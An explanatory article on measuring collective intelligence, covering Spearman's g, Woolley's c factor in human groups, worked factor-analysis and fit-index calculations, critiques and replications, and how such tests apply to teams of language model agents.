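# Measuring collective intelligence in teams of language model agents and in human-AI teams

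## What a collective intelligence score claims

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, make decisions and produce work together. Psychologists have studied it mostly in small teams of people. Some use a method borrowed from intelligence testing. They give groups varied tasks, examine how the results correlate across tasks, and reduce each group's results to one score. In 2026 researchers also began to use this method on teams of AI programs. The score rests on the fairly bold claim that a group has a general level of ability, much as a person is supposed to have, and that a few hours of testing can measure it.

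### General intelligence in individuals

The method goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904). In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, he took the class rankings of 33 boys at a preparatory school in Classics, French, English and mathematics, and tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He then calculated how closely the rankings agreed, which is measured by the correlation, written r. An r of 1 means two sets of results line up perfectly, 0 means one set doesn't help predict the other, and a negative r means people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

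Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, every correlation was positive. Some were perhaps unsurprising, such as those between Classics and French (0.83) and between English and mathematics (0.64). But the boys' ear for pitch also correlated with Classics (0.66). Their ranking in musical ability correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with ear for pitch (0.40), which would be odd if music and Classics drew on separate talents.

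The figures also followed an order. Every other ability correlated most strongly with Classics. Spearman argued that a single shared ability would produce this kind of order if each subject drew on it to a different degree. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each adds something specific of its own.

Twenty-two boys is a small sample, and Spearman wanted far more corroboration before anyone accepted the idea as a general principle. Later psychologists supplied it. They call the shared quantity the general intelligence factor, or g. A factor is a hidden quantity that researchers infer from the correlations among test scores, using a statistical procedure called factor analysis. In a typical battery of mental tests, g accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance, meaning the differences between people's scores.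 It also predicts outcomes such as school grades and success in many occupations.

Mental abilities could have been unrelated, or practicing one could have weakened the others. The g factor summarizes correlations but doesn't show what produces them, a question Spearman deliberately kept out of his paper.

### From people to groups

A century later, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* whether groups show the same pattern. They defined collective intelligence, or c, as a group's general ability across many different kinds of task. Researchers infer c when groups that do well on one task also tend to do well on others. Woolley and colleagues treated c as a property of the group itself and wanted to know whether it predicts anything that the members' abilities do not.

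If every task were a logic puzzle, a common factor would show only that some groups are better at logic puzzles. To vary the tasks, the team drew on a classification that the psychologist Joseph McGrath published in 1984. According to AcaWiki's *Typology of tasks*, McGrath sorted group tasks by four goals (generate, choose, negotiate, execute) and split each into two types. He arranged the eight types in a circle, along one axis from cooperation to conflict and another from conceptual to behavioral tasks.

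*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* lists the five tasks in the first study. The groups brainstormed uses for a brick, solved visual pattern puzzles from a standard intelligence test, reasoned about a moral problem, negotiated a plan for a shopping trip, and typed a difficult text against the clock. The tasks cover all of McGrath's goals.

That is decent coverage, but it depends on how good the classification is. *The Task Space*, a later attempt to describe group tasks along 24 dimensions, points out that McGrath's scheme puts a crossword and an algebra problem in the same category. The two differ in how much vocabulary and mathematics they need, and in how much room they leave for working together. A battery can include tasks from every part of the circle and still be an unrepresentative sample of what groups do.

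In the first study, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three and tested each person's intelligence before the group work began. The groups worked through the five tasks in sessions of up to five hours, then played checkers against a standardized computer opponent. Checkers was the criterion task, which the researchers kept out of the battery so they could test whether c could predict performance on a new task or only summarized the results that went into it.

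The score passed, correlating with the checkers result at r = 0.52. Members' average intelligence correlated with that result at only 0.18, and the most intelligent member's at 0.13. Neither of these two correlations was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. A correlation of 0.52 is strong for a psychological test, but it means that the score accounts for only about 27% of the variation in checkers performance.

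The second study was larger, with 152 groups of two to five people, a broader sample of tasks and a different test of individual intelligence. The criterion task was an architectural design problem, modeled on a complex research and development problem. Among 63 people who did the task alone, individual intelligence predicted performance (r = 0.33). Among groups, c predicted performance significantly, but members' average intelligence did not (r = 0.18).

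Woolley and colleagues also used a regression to compare c and the members' intelligence as predictors. It estimates what each predictor adds when the other is held fixed. The coefficients below are in standard deviations. For example, a group one standard deviation higher on c scored about half a standard deviation higher at checkers. The figures for the most intelligent member come from a separate calculation because that member's intelligence overlaps too much with the group's average.

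| Predictor | Checkers (Study 1) | Architectural design (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Average member intelligence | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Highest member intelligence | 0.01 | 0.12 |

A non-significant correlation isn't necessarily zero, especially with 40 groups, where a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to pass the usual threshold. Across the two studies combined, c correlated weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19), so smart members seem to help somewhat. The 2010 result is that c predicted the criterion tasks much better than the members' intelligence did.

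The researchers also found higher c in groups whose members shared speaking turns more evenly. Whether c is a single general factor has been disputed ever since. Riedl, in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, found support for one in data from 1,356 groups, but *g versus c*, a pair of meta-analyses, judged many of the studies it reviewed unsuitable for testing whether such a factor exists.

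### Teams of language model agents

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) defines an agent as a system built on such a model that can reason, plan and act with tools to accomplish tasks. Typically, a surrounding program gives the model a task, and the model replies with some reasoning and perhaps a command, such as a web search. The program runs the command, adds the result to the agent's context (the text the model is working from), and calls the model again, until the model gives an answer.

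In a multi-agent system, several agents contribute to a common result. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) notes that they coordinate mainly in ordinary language, as people do. This is partly why teams of agents can take tests designed for human groups, such as brainstorming uses for a brick, with little adaptation.

The easiest way to build a team of agents is to run one model several times. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a group as agents that all use the same model and tools and together give a single answer. Such agents share weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how a model responds to a given text.

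Copies of a model can still behave differently. Each has its own context, and a designer may give them different roles, such as planner and critic, or different tools. Even with identical instructions their answers vary, because a model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random. But the copies all share the same training, whereas strangers in a psychology experiment have each had a different education. As He and colleagues point out, the copies therefore make correlated errors, meaning that when one goes wrong, the others are more likely to go wrong too.

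Designers commonly combine agents by voting, by debate or through a coordinator. In a vote, each agent answers without seeing the others' work, and the program takes the most frequent answer. Voting helps when agents make different errors and the right answer keeps coming up, but the benefit levels off quickly when the agents are copies of one model.

In a debate, the agents answer first, then read each other's answers and reasons and revise their own, often for two or three rounds. This lets an agent that has spotted a mistake tell the others, but the agent can also give in to them. He et al. cite evidence that exchanging messages tends to pull agents toward the majority even when a minority is right.

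In a team with a coordinator, one agent divides up the task, passes the parts to the others and assembles their results. This suits work that divides easily into separate parts, but the result depends heavily on the coordinator. Many real systems mix these arrangements. All of them cost more to run than a single agent because every message uses tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write and that developers use to measure running costs.

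### Good at many tasks, or better than the members apart

People use the phrase "collective intelligence" to mean either that a group is good at many kinds of task or that it does better than its members would separately. Using the same phrase for both causes a fair amount of confusion.

Woolley's c compares groups with other groups. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a later study of c in groups that met online and face to face, describes the aim as finding out how far some groups are characteristically "smarter" than others across a wide range of tasks. By contrast, He and colleagues call a group collectively intelligent when it outperforms independent agents that have the same token budget.

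A group can have either property without the other. Take two imaginary teams, with scores out of 100 on a puzzle, a plan and a design:

| Team | Working together | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 88, 91 | 92, 90, 94 |
| B | 40, 35, 38 | 25, 20, 22 |

Team A does well on all three tasks, but its best member would have done slightly better working alone. Team B gains at least 15 points on every task from working together but still does poorly on all three. A c score, computed from a larger sample of teams, would rank A far above B, while comparing each team with its own members would rank B first.

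Cases like Team A are a particular concern with AI agents. Several copies of a strong model will probably do well on a varied battery of tasks because a single copy would. Their high scores are not evidence that the agents gained anything by talking to each other.

The 2010 studies don't answer the second question for people either. Woolley and colleagues could have compared the groups with the 63 people who worked on the architectural problem alone. Instead, they used the solo results to show that intelligence predicts solo performance, and did not report whether the groups produced better designs.

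*The Task Space* compared groups with individuals in an experiment where 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six, on 20 tasks at three levels of complexity. Depending on the task, groups did from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual working alone. Because the results varied so much, a gain on one task is a poor guide to the gain on another, and it would be risky to assume that a team has a fixed "teamwork bonus".

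The size of the gain also depends on whether the group is compared with its average member or its best one. If Team A's average member scores 70 on each task, the team scores about 20 points higher than that average but still lower than its best member.

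## Computing the score from a table of task results

Calculating c starts with a table that has one row per group and one column per task. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, the table had 40 rows and five columns: brainstorming, visual pattern puzzles, moral reasoning, the shopping trip and typing. The paper gives the correlations among the five columns, which are enough to redo most of the calculation by hand.

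### From raw scores to correlations

Researchers standardize the scores on each task before adding them up. Otherwise the total would be little more than a typing score, because typing scores ran from 148 to 1,169 and puzzle scores from 2 to 17. To standardize a task, they subtract its mean from every group's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The mean typing score was 596 and the standard deviation was 264, so a group with 860 gets +1 and a group with 332 gets −1. Every task then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

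The correlation between two tasks is then roughly the average product of the groups' standardized scores. If groups that do well on one task also tend to do well on the other, most of the products are positive and so is the average. These are the results for the 40 groups:

| | Brainstorming | Puzzles | Moral reasoning | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.30 | | | |
| Moral reasoning | 0.12 | 0.27 | | |
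| Shopping | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

All ten correlations are positive, and their average is 0.28. Only the three among puzzles, shopping and typing reach the threshold for statistical significance, which is about 0.31 for 40 groups. Brainstorming and moral reasoning correlate fairly weakly with every other task.

### Weighting the tasks

The simplest score would be the sum of the five standardized results. The usual first step in this kind of work is principal component analysis, which instead finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variance in the five tasks as a single score can. This sum, called the first component, gives more weight to tasks that correlate strongly with the others.

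Software finds the weights almost instantly, but a slower method is easier to follow. It starts with the plain sum of the task scores and correlates each task with that sum. For the published table, the correlations are 0.54 for brainstorming, 0.75 for puzzles, 0.56 for moral reasoning, 0.68 for shopping and 0.71 for typing. The method then uses these five numbers as weights in a new sum and correlates each task with the new sum. After several rounds, the values settle at 0.47, 0.79, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.76, in the same order. These are the loadings, which are the correlations between each task and the component.

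A group's score is its standardized results multiplied by the loadings and added up. Here is the sum for an invented group that types well and brainstorms badly, using the real means and standard deviations:

| Task | Group's result | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardized | Loading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 17 | 28.33 | 11.36 | −1.00 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| Puzzles | 14 | 11.05 | 3.02 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
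| Moral reasoning | 57 | 57.35 | 10.96 | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Shopping | 57 | 46.92 | 19.64 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Typing | 860 | 596.13 | 263.74 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The products add up to 1.40. Dividing by 2.16, the standard deviation of this sum across groups, gives a score of 0.65, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average group. If the same group had been good at brainstorming and bad at typing by the same margins, its score would have been 0.38, because typing has a larger weight. The weights come entirely from the correlations, so no one had to judge which tasks matter more, but a different choice of tasks would have produced different weights.

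### What 43% of the variance means

The squares of the five loadings also add up to 2.16. This is the component's eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for. Each standardized task has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 5, and 2.16 divided by 5 is 43%, the share that Woolley and colleagues report. The next component accounts for only 18%.

A simple approximation gets close to this figure without any extraction. For k tasks with an average correlation of r,

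share of variance ≈ (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With k = 5 and r = 0.28, the result is 42%. The formula is exact when all the correlations are equal.

The formula also gives a baseline for the 43%. If the tasks had nothing in common, r would be 0 and the share would still be 1/k, or 20% with five tasks, because a component can always account for one whole task. A first component with 20% of the variance is therefore no evidence that the five tasks share anything. The share also falls as the battery gets longer. With the same average correlation of 0.28, ten tasks would give 35% and twenty would give 32%, so comparing percentages across batteries of different lengths is misleading.

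In a real sample the baseline is higher than 20%. Unrelated tasks will correlate a little by luck, and the first component picks out whatever lucky pattern is strongest. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, use a result from random matrix theory to show how far this can go. With k unrelated tasks and n groups, the eigenvalues range up to about

(1 + √(k/n))²

For the first study's five tasks and 40 groups, the chance limit is 1.83, or 37% of the variance. For the second study's 152 groups, it is 1.40, or 28%. The theory strictly applies to very large tables, though Braeken and van Assen note that it works well even for small ones. The first study's 43% is only about six points above its limit. The second study's 44% is about sixteen points above, so it is much better evidence, even though the two percentages are almost the same.

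### Why the same data also give 31%

Woolley and colleagues also report figures of 31% for the first study and 35% for the second. These come from common-factor extraction, which models only the variance that the tasks share.

A component tries to account for all the variance in the tasks. That includes variance that no other task shares, such as a knack for typing or a lucky guess on a puzzle. A common factor only has to account for what the tasks share. In the calculation, the difference lies in the diagonal of the correlation table, where each task meets itself. Component analysis puts a 1 there. Common-factor analysis puts in an estimate of the part of the task's variance that it shares with the others, and refines the estimate until it matches the loadings. Applied to the published correlations, the two methods give:

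| Task | Component loading | Common-factor loading |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Puzzles | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Shopping | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Typing | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Share of variance | 43% | 31% |

This factor explains the least variance in the tasks that are weakly connected to the others. In brainstorming, it explains only about 10% (0.32 squared).

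Both percentages are correct, but they are easy to confuse. Woolley and colleagues place their 43% in the middle of the 30 to 50% range typical of g, whereas 31% would be at the bottom of that range. The comparison is fair only if the figures for individuals come from the same kind of extraction.

### Counting the factors

The calculation always produces a first component, so researchers need a way to tell whether it reflects anything real and whether there is a second real component. The oldest visual method is the scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The analyst looks for the point where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope and keeps the components above it. In both of Woolley's studies, the first eigenvalue is more than twice the second, and the rest decline gradually.

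A common rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor accounts for more variance than a single task. Braeken and van Assen point out that the rule has repeatedly failed in simulations. When tasks are unrelated, chance alone typically puts about half of the eigenvalues above 1.

Parallel analysis checks whether a factor could have arisen by chance. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of groups and tasks but no real correlations, and computes the eigenvalues of each. A factor from the real data counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds the matching one from the random data, usually taken at the 95th percentile. Woolley and colleagues report a cutoff of 1.38 and found exactly one factor above it in each study. Using the same cutoff for each study is slightly odd, since chance eigenvalues are larger in smaller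 samples, and 1.38 looks too low for 40 groups. The result still holds, because the factor's eigenvalue of 2.16 also exceeds the stricter cutoff of 1.83.

A more serious weakness is that parallel analysis tends to miss factors when they correlate with each other and only a few tasks measure each one. Both conditions could easily hold in small batteries of group tasks. Suppose four tasks measure two separate abilities, two tasks per ability, with every loading at 0.6 and a correlation of 0.6 between the abilities. Braeken and van Assen's formulas then give a first eigenvalue of 1.79, or 45% of the variance, and a second of 0.93. The average correlation among the tasks is 0.26. This battery would appear to have one factor by every method above, and its figures closely resemble Woolley's.

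### Fitting a one-factor model

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states a model in advance and checks how well it reproduces the correlations between task results. In the one-factor model, each task result is the hidden factor times a loading, plus something specific to that task. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two tasks must equal the product of their loadings.

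Based on the common-factor loadings above, puzzles and typing should correlate at 0.72 × 0.69 = 0.50, which matches the correlation observed in the groups. Brainstorming and typing should correlate at 0.32 × 0.69 = 0.22, but the observed correlation is 0.13. The model uses five loadings to reproduce ten correlations, which leaves five degrees of freedom (df), the number of ways its predictions can fail to match the data.

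The chi-square statistic (χ²) combines all the mismatches into one number and grows with the sample size. If the model is right, chi-square should be roughly equal to df. In their first study, Woolley and colleagues got 1.66 with df = 5 and a p-value of 0.89, so if the one-factor model were exactly true, 89% of samples this size would show a mismatch at least as big. Unlike in most significance tests, a high p-value here favors the model.

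Researchers usually add fit indices, which adjust chi-square in different ways. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, gives the formulas for the two that Woolley and colleagues rely on most. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, where N is the number of groups:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

When chi-square is smaller than df, researchers set the RMSEA to zero. One common convention treats 0.05 as good and 0.08 as mediocre. For the second study, chi-square was 5.85 with df = 5 and 152 groups, so the RMSEA is √(0.85/755), or 0.03. For the first study, chi-square was 1.66, which is less than the df of 5, so the RMSEA is zero (the paper prints 0.01).

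The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than a baseline model in which no tasks correlate at all. With d standing for χ² − df,

CFI = (d of the baseline − d of the model) / d of the baseline

A CFI of 1 is the best possible, and researchers generally want at least 0.95. The baseline for five tasks has 10 degrees of freedom, one for each correlation it sets to zero. In the first study, the baseline's chi-square is about 29, so its d is about 19. The one-factor model's d is below zero, so the CFI is 1 (the paper reports 0.99). The data therefore rule out five unrelated tasks and are compatible with one factor.

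### Why a good fit on 40 groups is weak evidence

The one-factor model's fit to the 40 groups doesn't rule out a second factor. Almost any reasonable model looks acceptable in a small sample, because the test can't distinguish a wrong model from chance variation. If 400 groups had produced the same correlations as the 40 did, chi-square would have been about 17 instead of 1.66, and the test would have rejected the one-factor model. Some of the mismatch in the 40 is probably noise, so a real sample of 400 might well fit better, but 40 groups are too few to tell whether it would.

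Forty is also well below the usual advice. Kenny gives 200 cases as a goal for this family of methods, structural equation modeling (SEM), though fewer can be enough for simpler models. Newsom's *Summary of Minimum Sample Size Recommendations* (2023) lists minimums of 100 to 400 for standard methods and explains that too many models failed to reach a solution in simulations with 50 cases.

Shi, DiStefano and colleagues, in *Evaluating SEM Model Fit with Small Degrees of Freedom*, tested how often the indices catch a wrong model. They generated artificial data, some from one factor and some from two factors that correlated at 0.6, and fitted a one-factor model to all of it. They then counted how often each index crossed the usual line for a bad fit (RMSEA above 0.06, CFI below 0.95). With four tasks and 50 cases, the indices flagged these shares of the datasets:

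| Loading of each task | RMSEA, one real factor | RMSEA, two real factors | CFI, one real factor | CFI, two real factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22% | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 57% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 98% | 4% | 91% |

With loadings of 0.4, the fit indices flag the right model about as often as the wrong one, so they are useless. With loadings of 0.6, they miss the second factor roughly half the time. Woolley's common-factor loadings average 0.53, between those two values. Her battery had five tasks rather than four, which helps a little, but her sample was smaller. A good fit in the first study is about what one would expect if c were a single factor, but it would not be very surprising with two factors either.

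The second study is more informative because it had 152 groups. A joint analysis found no sign that the factor structure differed between the two studies. Larger datasets can reveal more structure, however. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analyzed the 1,356 groups in Riedl's data and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors.

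### Predicting a task outside the battery

Another way to judge the score is by its correlation with performance. Woolley and colleagues report that c correlates with the tasks in the battery at between 0.38 (brainstorming) and 0.86 (puzzles). These correlations are partly circular, because each task is part of the score. Even five columns of random numbers would each correlate at about 0.45 with their sum.

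Leaving a task out of the sum lowers that task's correlation with it. Puzzles correlate at 0.75 with the plain sum of all five tasks, but at 0.56 with the sum of the other four. For brainstorming, the correlation drops by half, from 0.54 to 0.27. Psychologists call the difference part-whole inflation, and it is worst in short batteries, where each task makes up a large part of the total.

The correlation of 0.52 between c and checkers has no such inflation, because checkers was the criterion task and had no influence on the weights, so it is a harder test than any of the fit indices. With 40 groups the margin of error is wide, roughly 0.25 to 0.72, but it excludes zero. Riedl also found that the score predicted a range of outside tasks in that much larger dataset. In the first study, though, the groups played checkers at the end of the same session as the other tasks, so a group that was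 tired or in a bad mood that day might have done worse on everything.

The prediction also doesn't depend on the factor analysis. Individually, the five tasks correlate with checkers at between 0.17 and 0.44. The unweighted sum of the five standardized results correlates at 0.54, marginally better than c. So the checkers result is good evidence that a varied battery of group tasks measures something useful, but much weaker evidence that it measures a single ability, because a sum of several different abilities could predict checkers just as well.

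## Checking whether one factor is enough

Two groups can have the same c score even if one is good at puzzles and bad at planning and the other is the reverse. If a single ability explains performance on all the tasks, such differences are mostly noise, and the score loses little by ignoring them. If several abilities are involved, the score averages abilities that an evaluator would probably want to measure separately. Psychologists have argued for about a decade over whether one factor is enough, often by re-analyzing the same few datasets.

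### How much of each task the factor explains

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that the evidence for c was generally weak, mainly because the factor explains little of the variance in many of the tasks. A first component can account for 43% of the variance across the whole battery and still explain very little of it in some tasks.

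The second study from 2010 is a good example. *g versus c* lists the loadings of its ten tasks. Squaring a loading gives the share of that task's variance that the factor explains:

| Task | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Word completion | 0.75 | 56% |
| Visual pattern puzzles | 0.61 | 37% |
| Brainstorming | 0.58 | 34% |
| Typing | 0.48 | 23% |
| Spatial problems | 0.47 | 22% |
| Incomplete words | 0.47 | 22% |
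| Reproducing art | 0.34 | 12% |
| Estimation | 0.32 | 10% |
| Shopping trip | 0.23 | 5% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.11 | 1% |

The average is 22%, half the 44% that the first component accounts for in the same study. Part of the gap arises because a component also counts variance that the tasks don't share. The rest probably comes from how Woolley and colleagues combined the tasks. Their one-factor model had five degrees of freedom, which implies five scores rather than ten, and merging similar tasks into one score tends to raise the loadings. Whatever the cause of the gap, c is almost no help in picking a team for moral reasoning.

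In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence on how strongly the factor correlates with the tasks. In *g versus c*, researchers who are otherwise skeptical of c give it some support on this point. Across eight samples, c explained an average of 30% of the variance in a task, below the commonly recommended minimum of 50%. But g also explained an average of only 30% of the variance in the four parts of an ordinary intelligence test that 85 students took individually, even though a one-factor model fitted those parts almost perfectly. Many respected intelligence tests would also fail the 50% standard.

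Weak loadings don't refute a general factor, but they limit its use, because a score that is informative on average may be useless for the one task an employer cares about. Crede also expects groups to be less uniform than people. In a 2017 article published by the World Economic Forum, he explains that leadership, communication and decision-making skills each affect a team's performance, and argues that one general factor is too simple to capture them all.

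### Groups that were not trying

Crede and Howardson also suspected that the correlations were partly an artifact of low effort. Their example is a group that scores zero at naming uses for a brick. Almost anyone can think of a use for a brick, so a zero suggests that the members weren't trying or had misunderstood the task. If the same group then makes little effort on the typing and the puzzles, it scores at the bottom on every task. A few such groups are enough to make scores on unrelated tasks correlate.

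The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a share p of the groups makes no effort and scores d standard deviations lower than the rest on every task. Among the groups that do try, the tasks have nothing in common. The correlation between any two tasks across the whole sample is then

r = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

With 4 idle groups out of 40 and a gap of two standard deviations, r is 0.26. Five tasks with that average correlation give a first component with 41% of the variance. These figures are very close to the 0.28 and 43% in the first study, from 2010, even though the 36 groups that tried in this example have no general ability. A gap of two standard deviations isn't extreme, since a score of zero at brainstorming in that study would have been 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

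The checkers result doesn't rule this out, because a group that had given up by the end of the session would have lost at checkers too.

In their reply, Woolley and colleagues maintain that the data do not support the low-effort explanation. The published correlations support their position slightly. If idle groups were the cause, all the tasks would correlate with each other about equally, but the correlations in the first study ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. With only 40 groups, though, much of that spread could be noise.

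The two sides also disagree about whether effort is part of collective intelligence. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* lists a group's effort as one of three processes that produce collective intelligence, along with its strategy and its use of members' knowledge and skill. On that view, if a group scores low because it can't get its members to work, the test has correctly measured its low c. This is reasonable up to a point. If a person dozes through an intelligence test, the result is a bad measurement, but getting members to work is part of what a good group does.

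Evaluators need to know whether a group's level of effort is stable or specific to one session. A group that makes little effort on every task, every week, is a poor group, but one that was bored by a two-hour experiment might do well at work its members care about. Evaluators can't distinguish the two from a single session.

Crede and Howardson named one more artifact, the nesting of people in groups. Members bring their own abilities to every task, so a group's results could correlate even if working together added nothing. Testing for this requires separate data on the members.

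### Batteries that produced no single factor

Other researchers collected new data, with mixed results. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, studied 86 groups that worked together by text chat and found no collective intelligence factor. The groups brainstormed ways to increase tourism in a town, chose two of four applicants for a college place, and planned a shopping trip. As a further check, the groups managed a simulated candy factory.

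The first factor accounted for 42% of the variance, but this does not replicate the 43% found in 2010 because this battery had only three tasks. With three unrelated tasks, the first factor would account for 33% of the variance before sampling error, and by the formula from Braeken and van Assen, chance can raise that to about 47% in a sample of 86 groups.

The correlations are even less encouraging, as *g versus c* reports that only three of the six among the four tasks were positive. These all involve the candy factory (0.02, 0.01 and 0.15). The three correlations within the battery were therefore negative, so groups that did well on one of its tasks tended to do slightly worse on the others.

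Chat probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports a dominant factor in groups that also communicated only by text. The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. *g versus c* notes that there is little evidence that Barlow and Dennis's tasks are reliable as ability tests, and scores on unreliable tasks can't correlate strongly with anything, whatever the groups are like.

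Graf, Gimpel and Barlow (2019), in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, pooled 128 correlations from 13 studies of 745 teams to test whether one factor is enough. They sorted the tasks by McGrath's types and estimated one correlation for each pair of types. The estimates ranged from −0.17 to 0.17 and averaged roughly zero. A one-factor model fitted them badly, and the first factor explained 17% of the variance, only slightly more than the second (15%). They concluded that group performance has three factors, which they named idea generation, conflict resolution and execution.

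Each of the three factors has a high loading, between 0.89 and 0.99, on only one type of task and low loadings on the rest, so each factor represents just that task type. The pooled figures are better evidence of no shared ability than of three shared abilities.

The near-zero correlations are also hard to reconcile with the studies they came from. *g versus c* lists 171 correlations from a largely overlapping set of studies. Of these, 163 are positive, and the median is between 0.20 and 0.30. Graf and colleagues' regression adjusts for whether teams met face to face, online or both, which may have removed much of what the tasks had in common. They presented the analysis as work in progress.

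In the later version, Graf-Drasch and colleagues compared 21 studies. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* explains that they divided the tasks into well-structured and ill-structured ones. A well-structured task, such as a logic puzzle, has a clear strategy that leads to a single correct solution. An ill-structured task is ambiguous, allows several solutions and depends more on how the group interacts. They reached the more specific conclusion that one factor was enough for the well-structured tasks, but the ill-structured tasks needed several, depending on whether they called for creativity, planning, decisions or handling conflict.

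This would explain the chat groups fairly well, because none of Barlow and Dennis's three tasks has an obvious route to one right answer. It also fits the first 2010 study, where puzzles and typing correlated at 0.50 but brainstorming and moral reasoning correlated at only 0.12. The second study fits less well, because brainstorming had a higher loading (0.58) than typing, even though typing a given text is a highly structured task.

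### Two factors in 29 groups

Woolley and colleagues had borrowed their task categories from research on organizations. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, objected that a group version of g should start from tests that psychologists have validated as measures of intelligence. They gave 85 students, in 29 groups, two vocabulary tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, a brainstorming problem and a quiz about a short film.

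They began with the single-factor model, but an exploratory analysis pointed to more than one factor, so they also tried a distinction from research on individuals. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge. A model with a fluid factor (puzzles, brainstorming and the film quiz) and a crystallized factor (the two vocabulary tests) did fit better than a single factor:

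| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 10.25 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Fluid and crystallized | 6.93 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

Neither model fits well by the usual standards, and the two-factor model is only slightly better. Its extra factor lowers chi-square by 3.3 and uses one degree of freedom, for which the ordinary test requires a drop of 3.8. Parallel analysis suggested three factors. It is not surprising that these methods give different results with only 29 groups.

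It is also unclear how much the crystallized factor means. Two vocabulary tests will correlate because both test vocabulary, so any battery that includes two tests of the same skill is likely to produce a second factor. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may simply reflect the individual students' abilities.

They then tested whether the scores predicted performance on a task outside the battery. Each group imagined crashing on the moon and ranked 15 items by their value for survival. The correlation between the total battery score and performance on this task was only 0.11. With 29 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.46. A correlation as strong as the 0.52 for checkers is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with the 0.28 between c and the architectural task in the second study from 2010.

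The same scores were better predictors outside the laboratory. Among 30 students who shared their marks for group assignments, those marks had a correlation of 0.47 with their group's battery score. Students chose whether to share their marks, so the correlation may not hold for those who didn't.

### The general factor in 1,356 groups

In the studies up to 2021 that *g versus c* reviewed, every replication attempt by Woolley or her co-authors reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Some independent researchers found a single factor but attributed it to the members' intelligence. Independent researchers also tended to use different tasks, so it is unclear whether the researchers or the tasks explain the difference in results.

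Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, responded with much more data, combining 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Some groups met in person and others online, and some were made up of strangers while others already worked together. According to Rowe and colleagues, the average correlation between tasks was 0.27, almost the same as in the first study from 2010. The general factor accounted for 44% of the variance on average, and the one-factor model fitted very well. A correlation that consistent would be hard to attribute to chance, but idle groups could still contribute to it if they appeared regularly across the studies.

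As well as showing that the score predicts criterion tasks, Riedl and colleagues asked which features of a group best predict c itself, and ranked them in this order:

1. Collaboration process, meaning how the group works
2. Individual skill
3. Group composition, meaning who is in the group

According to the university's press release, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021), process was about twice as important as individual skill in a machine-learning analysis of what predicts collective intelligence. Age diversity, group size and the proportion of women also mattered. Groups with more women scored higher, and the members' social perceptiveness, their ability to judge what others think and feel, accounted for the link.

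Process ranks first among the predictors of c, but this ranking calls for some caution because the process measures and the test scores come from the same session. Woolley explains that groups take the test on a web platform that records each member's activity, and researchers calculate the process measures from those records. If typing more counts as making more effort and also raises the typing score, some of the connection is built in. The ranking describes what helps to predict c, and it would take an experiment to show that changing the process raises c.

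Rowe and colleagues raise a broader objection, which is that all 22 studies come from the same research program and its own test battery. About half were unpublished at the time, and the analysis left out independent studies, most of which disagree with it. The core battery consists of:

- brainstorming uses for an object
- brainstorming words
- unscrambling words
- visual pattern puzzles
- sudoku
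- typing text
- typing numbers
- memorizing pictures

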